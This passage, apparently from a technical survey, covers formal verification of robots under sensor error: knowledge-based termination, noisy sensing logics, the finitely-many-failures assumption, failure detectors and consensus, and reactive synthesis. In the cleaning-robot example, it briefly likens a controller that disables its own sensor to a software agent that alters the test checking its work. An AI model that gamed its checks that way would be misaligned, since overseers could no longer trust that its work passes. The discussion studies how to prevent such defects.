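The instruction "halt if and only if you know that you are in the goal" is circular, because a robot's program depends on what the robot knows, which in turn depends on the program. Both "halt only on a reading of 3" and "halt on a reading of 3 or more" carry out the instruction. A robot that halts only on 3 may read 2 at position 2, 4 at position 3 and 5 at position 4, and so pass through the goal to position 5. It therefore cannot know from a reading of 4 that it is in the goal, and it is correct not to halt. A robot that halts on 3 or more cannot reach position 5, so it knows from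 a reading of 4 that it is in the goal, and it is correct to halt.

Brafman, Latombe and colleagues (1994), in *Knowledge as a Tool in Motion Planning and Uncertainty*, introduced the problem of finding a sound and complete *termination condition*, a rule that tells a moving robot when to stop, for a given start and goal. For the robot on the line, a sound rule never halts it outside the goal, and a complete rule never lets it leave the goal after entering. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) describes halting on 3 or more as "a sound and complete solution". Halting only on 3 is sound but not complete. Neither rule guarantees that the robot reaches the goal, because the environment may never push it.

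Brafman and colleagues used a logic of time and knowledge to state general conditions under which sound and complete rules exist. They also characterised the best possible sound rules and found a natural example of an instruction about knowledge that has no canonical implementation. The robot on the line shows how an instruction can have two implementations.

A clock removes this ambiguity. Gammie relies on the fact that if agents can always tell the time, an instruction about knowledge has essentially one implementation. The robot's knowledge at step 4 depends only on the runs up to that step, which its earlier actions have already fixed. It can have moved at most four positions by then, so if it reads 3, 4 or 5, it knows that it is in the goal and halts. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the robot never passes position 4.

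What the robot remembers also affects whether it stays halted. *Theory Robot*, the part of Gammie's machine-checked proof that deals with this example, lets the environment push the robot again if it stops halting. A robot that remembers all its readings halts for good once it knows that it is in the goal. A robot with only a clock and its current reading can halt when it reads 3, stop halting when it reads 2, and repeat this forever, although it never drifts past position 4.

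With an error of 2, even a rule that takes the program into account cannot help a robot without a clock or memory. The robot must not halt on any reading up to 3, because it may be at position 1. But all three goal positions can produce such readings, so it can pass through the goal without halting and reach position 5. The readings there range from 3 to 7, so it must not halt on those either. The goal positions produce only readings from 0 to 6, so there is no reading on which the robot may halt inside the goal.

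A robot with a clock and a memory does slightly better. If it reads 4 at step 2, it must be at position 2 and may halt, since it has moved at most two positions and the error is at most 2. But if it reads 3 at every step after the start, it can never tell whether it stayed at position 1 or drifted to 5, so its rule can't be complete. The designer could widen the goal instead. If the robot may stop anywhere from 2 to 6, halting on a reading of 4 or more is both sound and complete. In general, a sensor error of up to e requires a goal of at least 2e + 1 neighbouring positions.

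A larger sensor error can also make the outcome less precise without making the task impossible. In Huang and van der Meyden's example, robot B starts at position 10 and moves left as long as it knows that its next step cannot cause a collision. With exact sensors, robot A can halt at 2 and B at 3. With errors of up to 1, A halts between 2 and 4 and B between 5 and 7.

### Sensing in logics of action

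Some robot programs test what the robot knows. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes a sonar-equipped robot that starts three units from a wall. It moves closer until it knows it is less than two units away, then backs up until it knows it is more than five units away. Verifying such a program requires a logic in which sensing changes what the robot knows.

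In one such logic, Scherl and Levesque added knowledge and sensing actions to the *situation calculus*, which represents each possible history of the world as a sequence of named actions, called a situation. Before a robot checks a door, the situations it considers possible include some where the door is open and some where it is closed. An accurate sensing action eliminates those that disagree with the real door. It never eliminates the actual situation, so if the robot considered that situation possible at the start, everything it knows remains true.

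*Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 1999) extends this approach to sensors and motors that make errors. It treats an unreliable action as a choice among exact ones. When a robot tries to advance by x, it performs advance(x, y), where y is the distance it really moves. The robot chooses x but does not control y. The paper also adds probabilities so that the robot has degrees of belief. A reading of 3.1 metres then makes the robot more confident that the wall is 3.1 metres away, without proving it, and the robot can take further readings.

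*A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2025) studies programs whose decisions depend on these degrees of belief. In its example, a robot is on a line with coffee at position 2. While the robot's degree of belief that it is at position 2 is below 1, the program lets it either move east or check for coffee. Each move takes it one or two positions east with equal probability, and the robot cannot tell which. The coffee sensor is accurate.

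They ask whether the robot eventually becomes certain, with probability 1, that it has reached the coffee. In their notation, this is

P₌₁[F B(hpos = 2 : 1)],

where hpos is the robot's position, F means "eventually", like ◇, and B(hpos = 2 : 1) means that the robot believes with degree 1 that it is at position 2. The property must hold for every way of choosing between moving and checking that depends only on what the robot has observed. It does not hold, because the program allows the robot to check for coffee forever without moving. If the robot is at 0, every check is negative and its beliefs never change.

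The property would fail even if the robot checked after every move. Starting from 0, it lands on 2, where the coffee is, with probability 1/2. Otherwise it lands on 1, and from there it is equally likely to reach 2 or jump over it. The robot therefore finds the coffee with probability 3/4. In the remaining cases it never finds the coffee because it cannot move back, even though its sensor makes no mistakes.

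Liu and Lakemeyer require the robot's model of its sensors and motors to match the real ones. Otherwise, the sensor could deliver a result the robot considers impossible, which would make its beliefs inconsistent. This can happen even with a correct model if the robot is certain of the wrong starting position. In their example, the robot is certain it starts at 0, but its real position may be further west. Suppose it starts at −5 and checks for the coffee after every move. After two moves and two negative checks, it is certain it is at 3, past the coffee, but it is really still west of the coffee. If it later lands on the coffee, it gets a positive signal it considers impossible. Liu and Lakemeyer write K for belief of degree 1, which can be false, unlike knowledge in Moses's sense.

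Noise in the coffee sensor would cause another problem. Suppose that each check is right 90% of the time and that the errors are independent. After one move from 0, the robot considers positions 1 and 2 equally likely. A positive check raises its belief in position 2 to 0.9, and another raises it to about 0.988, but no number of checks raises it to 1, so the program never stops. A programmer could lower the threshold from 1 to 0.95 and accept that the robot sometimes stops in the wrong place. This fix still depends on independent errors. If a stain on the lens causes a false signal, the next check will probably repeat the error.

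Liu and Lakemeyer also show that no algorithm can verify properties of this kind for all belief programs, although they identify a restricted class for which one can.

### Allowing a small chance of error

Suppose we weaken the requirement so that, when the robot drives, its path must be clear with a probability of at least 99%. The Knowledge of Preconditions theorem no longer applies, because a clear path is no longer a necessary condition for driving. Zamir and Moses address this case using approximate knowledge.

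For each local state s, let b(s) be the probability that the path is clear, given that the robot is in s. If s alone determines whether the robot drives, the probability that the path is clear when it drives is the average of b(s) over the states in which it drives, weighted by how often it drives in each. A requirement of 99% therefore constrains only the average. A robot could drive 99 times when the path is certainly clear and once when it is certainly blocked, and still meet the requirement.

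The average limits how often the robot can drive with low confidence. If b(s) were 0.9 or less in more than 10% of the drives, those drives alone would push the share of blocked paths above 1%. So in at least 90% of its drives, the robot's local state must make a clear path more than 90% likely. A designer who finds this too lax can require b(s) to be at least 0.99 in every state in which the robot drives. This stricter requirement is the closest counterpart to the original theorem, but it replaces truth in all indistinguishable situations with a high probability.

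Both requirements need a premise about how often paths are blocked, as well as one about the sensor. For example, suppose a robot drives whenever its sensor reports "clear", and the sensor misses 1% of obstacles but never reports one that is not there. In a building where half of all paths are blocked, a path reported as clear is blocked about 1% of the time, and the robot just meets the 99% requirement. In a storeroom where 99% of paths are blocked, a path reported as clear is blocked about half the time.

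## Sensor failures that stop after finitely many cycles

The original proofs about the rescue robot and the bottle robot require every sensor report to be right. A designer who cannot guarantee that may still be able to guarantee that the errors eventually stop. This premise is the *finitely-many-failures assumption*, ◇□c, where c again means that the sensor's report is right in the current cycle. It does not help prove safety, but it is enough for many proofs that an agent reaches its goal.

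### What the assumption allows

□c implies ◇□c, which implies □◇c. Under □c, an agent can rely on the report it has just received. Under ◇□c, every report is correct from some cycle onward, but the agent cannot tell whether it has reached that cycle, so it cannot rely on the latest report. Under □◇c, there may be no such cycle, because errors can recur forever.

The assumption also allows any finite number of errors in a run, with no upper bound that holds for all runs. For example, a sensor that works for ten years, fails for a week and never fails again satisfies ◇□c.

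### Why it cannot help to prove safety

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a liveness property as one that a run can still satisfy after any finite beginning. The assumption ◇□c is a liveness property because the sensor can be right forever after any finite series of reports, even if all of them were wrong.

This limits what a verifier can prove by assuming ◇□c. If the assumption is enough to prove that an agent has a safety property P, then the agent has P even when its sensor readings are arbitrary. Suppose instead that some run with arbitrary readings violates P. Because P is a safety property, the violation is final after some number n of cycles. A second run that begins with the same n cycles, and in which every later report is right, contains at most n errors. It therefore satisfies ◇□c but still violates P, which contradicts the verifier's result.

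The assumption therefore allows the sensor to misbehave for any finite period. Under ◇□c, as with arbitrary readings, only a parked robot could be proved never to hit a wall, because a sensor that reports "clear" until the robot has hit the wall and is correct from then on satisfies the assumption.

Deadlines are safety properties too. For example, an hour without success refutes "the robot finds the survivor within an hour". A verifier who assumes only ◇□c can therefore prove that the robot eventually finds the survivor, but can prove that it does so within an hour, or even a year, only if the robot would meet that deadline with arbitrary sensor readings.

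The argument requires that, after any finite run, the sensor can still be right from then on. Abadi and Lamport's *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* describes a system by a state machine, which fixes the steps it may take, and a supplementary property, which states its liveness requirements. Such a pair is *machine closed* if every finite run of the state machine can be extended to an infinite run of the machine that also has the supplementary property. Here, the state machine is the agent and its world with arbitrary readings, and the supplementary property is ◇□c. *Machine Closure* (2020), which gives Lamport's definition, compares a failure of the condition to painting oneself into a corner, because each step satisfies the safety requirements but the system reaches a state from which it can no longer satisfy the liveness requirement.

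This condition can fail if a modeller adds the realistic detail that a collision destroys the robot's sensor, which from then on reports "clear" while the robot stands against the wall. Every run with a collision then contains infinitely many errors, so ◇□c excludes it. The verifier can therefore prove that the robot never collides, even if its program ignores the sensor and drives at full speed. The proof is valid, but it shows only that the robot does not crash in runs where its sensor survives.

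*Comments on Safety and Liveness from a Methodological Point of View* (2016) warns that ordinary steps in relating an abstract specification to a concrete one can destroy machine closure, and that specifications without it will probably arise in any approach that handles liveness. A verifier who adds detail to a model should therefore recheck that every finite run can continue with correct readings. If a safety proof that failed before the change now succeeds, the verifier should examine the sensor assumption first.

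### When an agent still reaches its goal

Liveness depends on the state in which errors leave the system, where the *state* includes everything that affects the system's future, both in the program's memory and in the world. Arbitrary readings can put the system in various states before it achieves its goal. If the program reaches the goal from every such state whenever all later readings are right, then it reaches the goal in every run that satisfies ◇□c.

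The proof starts from the fact that any run satisfying ◇□c has a last wrong reading. If the system has not reached its goal by then, it is in one of the states just described. All later readings are right, so it reaches the goal.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose that errors can lead the system into a state from which it may never reach its goal, even with perfect sensors. Then some run enters this state, has perfect sensing from then on, and never reaches the goal, even though it satisfies ◇□c. A verifier can therefore ignore the timing and number of errors and check only which states they can lead to, and whether the system always reaches its goal from those states with perfect sensors.

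This condition is closely related to *self-stabilisation*, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1974 for networks of machines that can read only their neighbours' states. A system is self-stabilising if, from any starting state, it reaches a legitimate state after finitely many steps and then stays in legitimate states. It recovers however it got into a bad state, as long as nothing disturbs it during recovery. If "legitimate" means that the goal has been reached, a program that is self-stabilising with perfect sensors tolerates any finite number of sensor errors.

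The tolerance condition is weaker than self-stabilisation. It covers only states that sensor errors can produce, while Dijkstra's definition covers every state, including those caused by corrupted memory. It also doesn't require the system to stay at its goal. Even so, the condition can be impossible for robots to meet, because part of their state is physical. If a robot falls down a flight of stairs because of a false belief, its program can correct the belief but cannot get the robot back up the stairs.

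### One missed human and many missed bottles

Neither Dennis and colleagues nor Clark and colleagues examine sensors that fail only finitely many times. The derivations below apply the results above to their programs and are not from either paper.

The rescue robot never returns to a square that it has marked as empty, so a single missed detection makes it fail. Suppose the motors work, the human stays still, and the sensor misses the human once but never makes another mistake. The robot correctly finds nothing in the other eight squares, concludes that the whole area is empty and leaves. This run satisfies ◇□correct_sensors, but the robot never finds the human.

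The robot stays mistaken because its stored belief that the human's square is empty keeps it from taking the reading that would correct the error.

When the sensor falsely detects a human, the first robot tells the second that there is a human in the first robot's current square, and the program has no rule for withdrawing the message. Even if the sensor is right from the next cycle onward, the second robot is already on its way to the wrong place.

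A small change to the program makes it tolerate missed detections. The robot now visits the nine squares in a fixed rotation until it sees the human, and never crosses a square off its list. After the last missed detection, it needs at most nine more looks to find the human. But if nobody is in the building, the robot searches forever.

Suppose the bottle robot's camera makes no false detections and misses a bottle in only finitely many cycles. The earlier proof that the robot eventually sees a bottle still works if it starts from the cycle after the last miss. Clark and colleagues put their physics premise under "always" in their formula, so the premise still applies then, however many bottles the camera has already missed.

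The program recovers because it keeps no record of its failures. Each new batch of percepts replaces the previous one, so the first correct batch removes every false percept from the robot's beliefs. Clark and colleagues call the related ability of such programs to recover from setbacks *elasticity*. This ability does not help in one case they describe, where someone moves the bottle away whenever the robot is about to reach it, and the robot chases the bottle until its battery runs out.

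The bottle robot can turn forever even if its camera gives infinitely many correct readings (□◇c). Its default rule turns it a quarter turn per second, so a stationary bottle passes the camera every four seconds. If the camera misses the bottle on every pass but correctly reports no bottle the rest of the time, most of its reports are correct, but the robot never stops turning. Under ◇□c, the misses must eventually stop, because every reading is correct from some point on.

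False detections are more dangerous for this robot because they make it move. If the camera falsely reports a bottle far ahead, the robot drives forward at 4.5 centimetres per second, so a false report lasting 20 seconds moves it 90 centimetres. On an open floor with bottles in every direction, it can start turning again once the report stops and find one. If there is an edge within those 90 centimetres, the robot falls, and later correct readings cannot undo the fall. Whether the robot tolerates finitely many false detections therefore depends on the room as well as the program.

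### What a known limit adds

Like ◇□c, the premise "at most N readings are wrong in the whole run" allows only finitely many errors, but it sets the same limit N for every run. This makes it a safety property, since a log with N + 1 errors refutes it. Because the premise excludes some finite stretches of misbehaviour, it can help to prove that something bad never happens.

For the rescue robot, the bad event is declaring an area empty while someone is inside. Suppose the sensor makes no false detections and misses the human at most N times. If the robot looks N + 1 times at a square that contains the human, at least one look succeeds, so a square is empty if all N + 1 looks find nothing. This is the argument about silent obstacle detectors from the previous section, with repeated looks in place of additional detectors. For N = 2, the robot needs three looks at each of the nine squares, or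 27 in total.

A program must look at every square in an area at least three times before it declares the area empty. If it looked at some square only twice, the human could be there and the sensor could have missed the human both times. The limit of two misses applies to the whole building, but this doesn't reduce the number of looks needed, because the sensor can miss the human only in the square where the human is.

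The order of the looks affects how soon the robot finds someone. Suppose the human is in the last square and the sensor makes no mistakes. The robot finds them on its 25th look if it looks three times at each square before moving on, but on its ninth if it makes three rounds of the building. In the worst case, with two misses in the last square, both orders need 27 looks. Making rounds also requires more driving if the building is empty.

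Allowing false detections as well requires few extra looks. Suppose at most N readings are wrong, in either direction. The robot stays in each square until it has received the same reading N + 1 times. That reading must be right, because at most N readings can be wrong. Each square takes N + 1 correct readings plus any wrong ones the robot receives there, so the total is at most 9(N + 1) + N. For N = 2, this is 29 looks, two more than before.

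If the number of errors is finite but unknown, the robot can never soundly declare the area empty, however many times it looks. Every history of negative readings also occurs in some permitted run with a human present. Even a thousand negative readings of a square could all be misses. If there are no false detections, the robot can still find the human by making rounds forever, and it can trust any sighting.

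If the sensor may also give finitely many false detections, the robot cannot trust a sighting either. It can still keep a list of the latest reading from each square. If the human stays put, the list is right from some round onward, but the robot never knows when that round has come. It can act on the list whenever the action is reversible, such as driving back to a square for another look.

*Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus* (2012) reaches a similar result for agents that reason about actions. It assumes that accurate sensing, combined with the agent's other actions, would be enough to identify the actual situation. It then argues that an agent can still do so if only a limited number of its sensing actions are wrong, even if it doesn't know which ones. The main result is about errors that are statistically rare, and the proof is simplest for an agent that keeps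 repeating the same series of actions. The original rescue program looks at each square only once, so it cannot benefit from repetition.

### Computers that suspect each other of having crashed

Distributed computing has a well-developed theory of sensors that are eventually right. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, study networks of programs, called processes, that exchange messages. A process may crash, and crashes are permanent. Messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, so a process that receives nothing from another cannot tell whether the other has crashed or is slow.

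Each process has a *failure detector*, a component that lists the processes currently suspected of having crashed. The detector is a sensor for the fact "process q has crashed". A missed detection occurs when a crashed process is not on the list, and a false detection occurs when a working process is on it. The detector can change its list at any time.

*Completeness* limits missed detections, and *accuracy* limits false ones. Under *strong completeness*, every crashed process eventually appears permanently on the list of every process that does not crash. Under *eventual strong accuracy*, no working process suspects another working process after some point in time. Chandra and Toueg call a detector with both properties *eventually perfect*. Such a detector satisfies ◇□c for every process's list.

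They also define a much weaker condition, *eventual weak accuracy*, which requires only one working process that no working process suspects after some time. The detectors may forever keep adding all the other processes to their lists of suspects and removing them again. No process can tell when that time has come or which process is the trusted one.

The main application is *consensus*. Each process proposes a value, and all working processes must decide on the same one. Without a failure detector, no deterministic method can guarantee this if messages may be arbitrarily slow and even one process may crash, as Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed in 1985. Chandra and Toueg prove that eventual weak accuracy, together with completeness, is enough if more than half of the processes never crash. Their method works in rounds, with a different process as coordinator each time:

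1. Every process sends the coordinator its current preferred value and the number of the round in which it adopted this value.
2. The coordinator waits for a majority of these messages, selects the value with the highest round number and sends it to everyone.
3. Each process waits until it receives this value or its failure detector suspects the coordinator. If the value arrives, the process adopts it and confirms. If not, it sends a refusal.
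4. The coordinator waits for replies from a majority. If all of them are confirmations, it tells everyone to decide on the value.

Two processes can never decide on different values, even if the failure detectors are always wrong. Once a majority has adopted a value, every later coordinator also receives messages from a majority. Any two majorities share at least one member, so the coordinator receives the adopted value and uses the round numbers to select it again. The proof needs accuracy only to show that the processes eventually decide. At some point the trusted process becomes coordinator, no process suspects it, and its round succeeds.

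This division of work matches what ◇□c can support. The safety proof must hold for arbitrary readings, while the liveness proof can rely on the eventual assumption. Chandra and Toueg count it as an advantage that an application "may lose liveness but not safety" if the detector never meets its specification.

The requirement for a majority comes from the same limit. Suppose five out of ten processes may crash. Five propose 0 and the other five propose 1. None crashes, but messages between the two groups are slow, and each group's detectors report that the other group has crashed. Each group must decide on its own, because it would have to if the report were true. One decides on 0 and the other on 1. The messages then arrive and the detectors make no further mistakes, but the disagreement is permanent. If some working process is *never* suspected, however, consensus is possible no matter how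 many of the others crash.

Some tasks need perfect detectors from the start. In *terminating reliable broadcast*, one process is supposed to send a message, and all working processes must eventually deliver either that message or a notice that the sender is faulty. They may deliver the notice only if the sender has crashed. Chandra and Toueg state that an eventually perfect detector is not enough for this task, even if at most one process can crash. The notice, like the rescue robot's declaration that an area is empty, is a final statement based on silence. Assuming that detection errors eventually stop never makes it safe to issue either one.

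An appendix to the paper considers systems of n processes in which up to f may crash, where f is at least half of n. Consensus is then possible with detectors that make at most m false suspicions in total if and only if m ≤ n − f, the minimum number of processes that keep working. With ten processes of which seven may crash, consensus is possible if the limit is three but not if it is four. It is also impossible if the total is finite but has no known limit.

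The appendix counts mistakes differently from c. A detector makes one mistake each time it adds a working process to its list, however long the process stays there. A detector that never drops a false suspicion has therefore made only one mistake, although its report is wrong in infinitely many cycles. Chandra and Toueg exclude this case by requiring a detector to drop a suspicion once its own process has proof that the suspicion was false, such as a reply the suspected process sent later. Anyone who reads "the sensor fails at most three times" in a specification needs to know whether a failure is one wrong reading or a period of wrong readings that may last for months.

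### Forever, or long enough

Chandra and Toueg accept that real detectors cannot be right forever, writing that "of course this cannot be achieved in a real system". They argue that this is unnecessary in practice. For a task with an end, such as consensus, the detectors only have to behave correctly for long enough to complete it. For a task without an end, such as delivering a stream of messages, they have to do so repeatedly, each time for long enough to deliver a few more. In a network with no limits on delay, nobody can say how long "long enough" is, because even a single step may take any amount of time, so it is simpler to write "forever".

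They also show how a detector can come to satisfy the assumption. Each process regularly sends a message that it is alive. If another process hears nothing for a certain time, it suspects the sender. If a message then arrives, it withdraws the suspicion and waits longer in future. If message delays and the relative speeds of the processes have limits, the waiting time becomes long enough after finitely many mistakes, and the false suspicions stop. The limits may be unknown and may apply only from some unknown time onward. Given such limits, ◇□c is a theorem about the detector, so engineers can argue that the limits hold instead of assuming that the errors end.

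The Isis toolkit, a system for building such networks, instead removes any suspected process from its groups. This in effect forces the process to crash, so the detector's reports always look correct. Chandra and Toueg point out that this makes mistakes more harmful, so Isis has to wait a long time before it suspects a process (the wait was more than ten seconds).

A camera or sonar usually has nothing comparable to the lengthening waiting time. A late message reveals that a process's suspicion was false, but the rescue robot receives no such correction after it misses a human. Its sensor may therefore keep failing at the same rate.

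Suppose each reading has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Then, with probability 1, the errors never stop. The assumption ◇□c, that the readings are eventually always correct, is false in practically every run, and a guarantee that rests on it is vacuous for this machine. The objection is therefore correct if the assumption is taken literally, and better hardware does not answer it, because an error rate of one in a billion leads to the same result.

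The defence still works if the theorem is restated. If the program reaches its goal within L cycles of perfect sensing from every state that errors can produce, then one stretch of L correct cycles is enough, whatever happens before or after it. The proof is the same, except that the start of this stretch replaces the last error. This version needs a value for L, and not every proof provides one. For example, the physics premise about the bottle robot is only that a bottle *eventually* comes in front of it. For a stationary bottle, L is the number of cycles in one full turn, which takes four seconds.

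Once L is known, the usefulness of the defence depends on the failure rate. If the bottle robot takes ten readings per second, it needs 40 correct readings in a row. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a stretch of 40 has about a 96% chance of being error-free, so the robot rarely has to wait long. A task that needs an hour of perfect sensing requires 36,000 correct readings in a row. At the same error rate, the average wait for such a stretch is about 14 billion years. The theorem with ◇□c doesn't distinguish between these tasks, because it implies only that each eventually succeeds.

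A known failure rate also lets the designer of a search robot calculate things that ◇□c does not determine, such as how likely a human is to remain undetected after three looks. This calculation, too, works only if the errors are independent. Smoke in one corner of a building can make them dependent by hiding a person from a hundred looks in a row.

Some goals require more than a long stretch of correct sensor readings. For example, a robot may have to reach a charging station and stay there permanently. Under ◇□c, one can prove that after the last error the robot arrives and never leaves again. If errors keep occurring, one of them may send the robot away, and it then has to return. A series of error-free stretches can therefore guarantee at most that the robot reaches the station infinitely often.

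A sensor can also break permanently. For example, one with a cracked lens may never give another correct reading. If a model contains only permanent failures, every reading after a wrong one is also wrong. The assumption ◇□c then excludes every failure and is equivalent to □c.

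## Building controllers that survive broken assumptions

The rescue robot tolerates missed detections only after someone rewrites its program. In *reactive synthesis*, an algorithm writes the program instead. An engineer specifies the guarantees the controller must meet and the assumptions it may rely on, and the algorithm either constructs a controller or reports that none exists. The controller is correct by construction, but only while its assumptions hold. Its behaviour after they fail depends on how the specification connects assumptions and guarantees.

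### Synthesis as a game

The algorithm treats the specification as a game between the controller and its environment. In each cycle, the environment chooses the inputs, such as sensor readings, and the controller then chooses the outputs, such as motor commands. The controller wins if the resulting run satisfies the specification. A strategy that wins against every environment is a correct controller, and a specification with such a strategy is *realisable*.

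To solve a game with a safety guarantee, the algorithm starts with all the states that satisfy the guarantee. It removes every state from which the environment can force the run out of the remaining set in one cycle, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. In the states that remain, the controller always has a safe reply. If the guarantee is to reach a goal, the algorithm works backwards from the goal, collecting the states from which the controller can force the run to reach it in one cycle, then in two, and so on.

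Synthesis from arbitrary formulas of linear temporal logic takes doubly exponential time. Much of the work on robots therefore uses a restricted form called generalised reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). In the version that Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, describe, a specification is an implication with three kinds of formula on each side:

- *Initial conditions* restrict the first cycle.
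- *Safety conditions* have the form □ψ, where ψ relates the values in one cycle to those in the next.
- *Liveness conditions* have the form □◇ψ, so ψ must hold infinitely often.

The formulas on the left are the assumptions and those on the right are the guarantees. Solving time is polynomial in the number of states, but each additional yes-or-no variable can double that number.

In one of Ehlers and Raman's examples, a robot patrols five regions and must switch on its camera exactly when it senses a person. The guarantee is □(○camera ↔ ○person), where ○ means "in the next cycle". The specification lists no assumptions, yet it relies on an accurate sensor, because the variable "person" stands for both the sensor's reading and whether a person is there. Hadas Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who helped to establish GR(1) synthesis in robotics, also treat sensor readings as facts, so their guarantees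 hold for perfect sensors.

An engineer could make the premise explicit with two variables, "person" for the fact and "seen" for the reading, and the assumption □(seen ↔ person). But in an ordinary GR(1) game the controller observes every input, including "person". Jie Fu, Rayna Dimitrova and Ufuk Topcu consider complete and precise sensing an unrealistic premise, and they study games in which the controller observes only part of the state. Such a controller has to track the set of states the game might be in. A game with n states can have up to 2ⁿ such sets, which makes it much harder to solve.

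With only one variable, a wrong reading may or may not contradict an assumption. An obstacle that seems to jump across the room contradicts an assumption about how obstacles move. But if the sensor misses a person who has just walked in, the readings are consistent with every assumption, and the controller satisfies its specification even though its camera is off while a person is present. Most of the methods below deal only with errors that contradict an assumption.

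### A robot that blocks its own camera

Suppose a cleaning robot has an arm that it can hold in front of its camera, and it may mop only while the camera has a clear view. The environment controls "view", and the robot controls "arm_up" and "mop". The specification has two assumptions:

- □(arm_up → ○¬view): a raised arm blocks the view in the next cycle.
- □◇view: the camera has a clear view infinitely often.

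It also has two guarantees:

- □(mop → view): the robot mops only with a clear view.
- □◇mop: the robot mops infinitely often.

One controller keeps the arm down and mops whenever the view is clear. Another raises the arm in the first cycle and never lowers it, so the camera never has a clear view again. The second assumption is then false and the implication is true, although the robot never mops. Both controllers win the game, and the algorithm does not favor the first. The controller that raises the arm makes its own guarantee vacuous, much as a software agent might alter the test that checks its work.

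Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, trace this defect to the implication, under which a run fails only if the assumptions hold and the guarantees do not. A controller may also stop meeting its guarantees after a violation it did not cause. In their example, an air traffic system must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, a synthesised controller may stop serving planes altogether, because the specification no longer requires anything of it.

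GR(1) synthesis tools usually use a *strict* implication, under which the controller must satisfy its safety guarantees for as long as the environment satisfies the safety assumptions. This stops a controller from breaking a safety guarantee now because it can force the environment to break an assumption later. It does not stop the cleaning robot from never mopping, because never mopping satisfies the robot's only safety guarantee.

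A stronger remedy requires that the environment can satisfy the assumptions whatever the controller does. An engineer can check this by running the synthesis algorithm with the roles of controller and environment swapped. The cleaning robot's specification fails the check because no environment can provide a clear view while the arm is up. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong, since it rejects some specifications that have well-behaved controllers.

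Ehlers and Raman use a different test, which adds the impossible guarantee □◇false so that the controller can win only by making an assumption fail. If the controller can still win from a state, it can violate the assumptions from there. They applied the test to a robot that shares a small workspace with a second robot. The specification assumed that if the two were next to each other and the first stayed put, the second would eventually move. The test found positions from which the first robot could violate this assumption by trapping the second. They changed the assumption so that it also counted as satisfied in the top row, where the trapping occurred. The specification was still realisable, and the test no longer found any such positions.

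The same kind of change works for the cleaning robot. If the second assumption becomes □◇(view ∨ arm_up), keeping the arm up forever satisfies it. A controller that does this violates □◇mop while all the assumptions hold, so it loses. The controller that keeps the arm down still wins.

Bloem and colleagues compare many such approaches against four goals: satisfying the guarantees when the assumptions hold, satisfying them as well as possible when the assumptions fail, continuing to try when success is no longer certain, and helping the environment to keep the assumptions. Part of their comparison is:

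| Approach | Correct under the assumptions | Does its best after a violation | Keeps trying without certainty | Helps the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain implication | Yes | No | No | No |
| Strict implication | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Tolerating some violations | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Robust synthesis | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Best-effort strategies | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Handing over to a human | Partly | No | Yes | No |
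| Assume-guarantee synthesis | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds in all the same environments and at least one more. Assume-guarantee synthesis constructs both components together so that each works with any version of the other that meets its own specification. None of the approaches that Bloem and colleagues survey achieves all four goals.

### Finitely many violations, finitely many failures

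Robust synthesis changes what the controller must do after an assumption fails. In *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012) call a system robust if finitely many violations of the safety assumptions cause only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees. They added this requirement to RATSY, a tool for GR(1) synthesis.

The first example is an arbiter, a controller that gives two clients access to a shared resource. It must grant each request in the next cycle and never grant access to both clients at once. The assumption is that the clients never make requests at the same time. One correct controller enters a dead state after the first simultaneous request and never grants access again. A robust controller grants one of the two requests, drops the other and continues normally.

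RATSY constructs a robust controller in four steps:

1. *It reduces the liveness conditions to two counters.* Counter x waits for the first liveness assumption to hold, then the second, and so on, and returns to 0 after the last. It therefore reaches 0 infinitely often exactly when every liveness assumption holds infinitely often. Counter y does the same for the guarantees. The liveness part of the specification becomes □◇(x = 0) → □◇(y = 0).
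2. *It allows violations in the game.* The original game has no moves that break a safety condition. RATSY adds them and marks them with two flags: ok_e is false in a cycle in which the environment breaks a safety assumption, and ok_s is false in a cycle in which the controller breaks a safety guarantee.
3. *It adds the robustness condition* □◇¬ok_s → □◇¬ok_e. If the controller fails infinitely often, the environment must have failed infinitely often too.
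4. *It solves the game for both conditions together.* Each has the form "if a happens infinitely often, so does b", which is called a *Streett pair*, so this is a two-pair Streett game. The resulting strategy uses an extra bit of memory to record which of the two conditions to work on next.

The robustness condition is equivalent to ◇□ok_e → ◇□ok_s, which means that if the environment eventually stops breaking its assumptions, the controller eventually stops breaking its guarantees. This fits the earlier result that assuming finitely many failures cannot help to prove a safety property, because after a violation, robust synthesis requires only that a safety guarantee G eventually hold forever (◇□G), not that it always hold (□G). The flags do not appear in the liveness condition in step 1, so the controller must still meet its liveness guarantees even if the safety violations never stop.

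Bloem and colleagues tested the method on arbiters with different numbers of clients and measured the size of the controller in lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits:

| Clients | Size without robustness | Size with robustness | Time without robustness | Time with robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 501 | 0.04 s | 0.15 s |
| 5 | 324 | 5,614 | 0.18 s | 11 s |
| 10 | 1,072 | 90,215 | 0.81 s | 58 min |
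| 15 | 2,215 | 6.2 million | 3.3 s | 7.3 h |

The computation required grows so fast that a circuit of 15 simple clients is impractical. In simulations, the controllers recovered quickly, usually with one failure or none after each violation. The definition does not require this, because it sets no limit on how many failures a single violation may cause. Other methods limit the ratio between failures and violations.

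For a robot, the flag ok_e records only errors that contradict an assumption. If a sensor misses a person but its readings remain plausible, ok_e stays true, and neither condition requires the robot to recover from the mistake.

### How many violations a controller can tolerate

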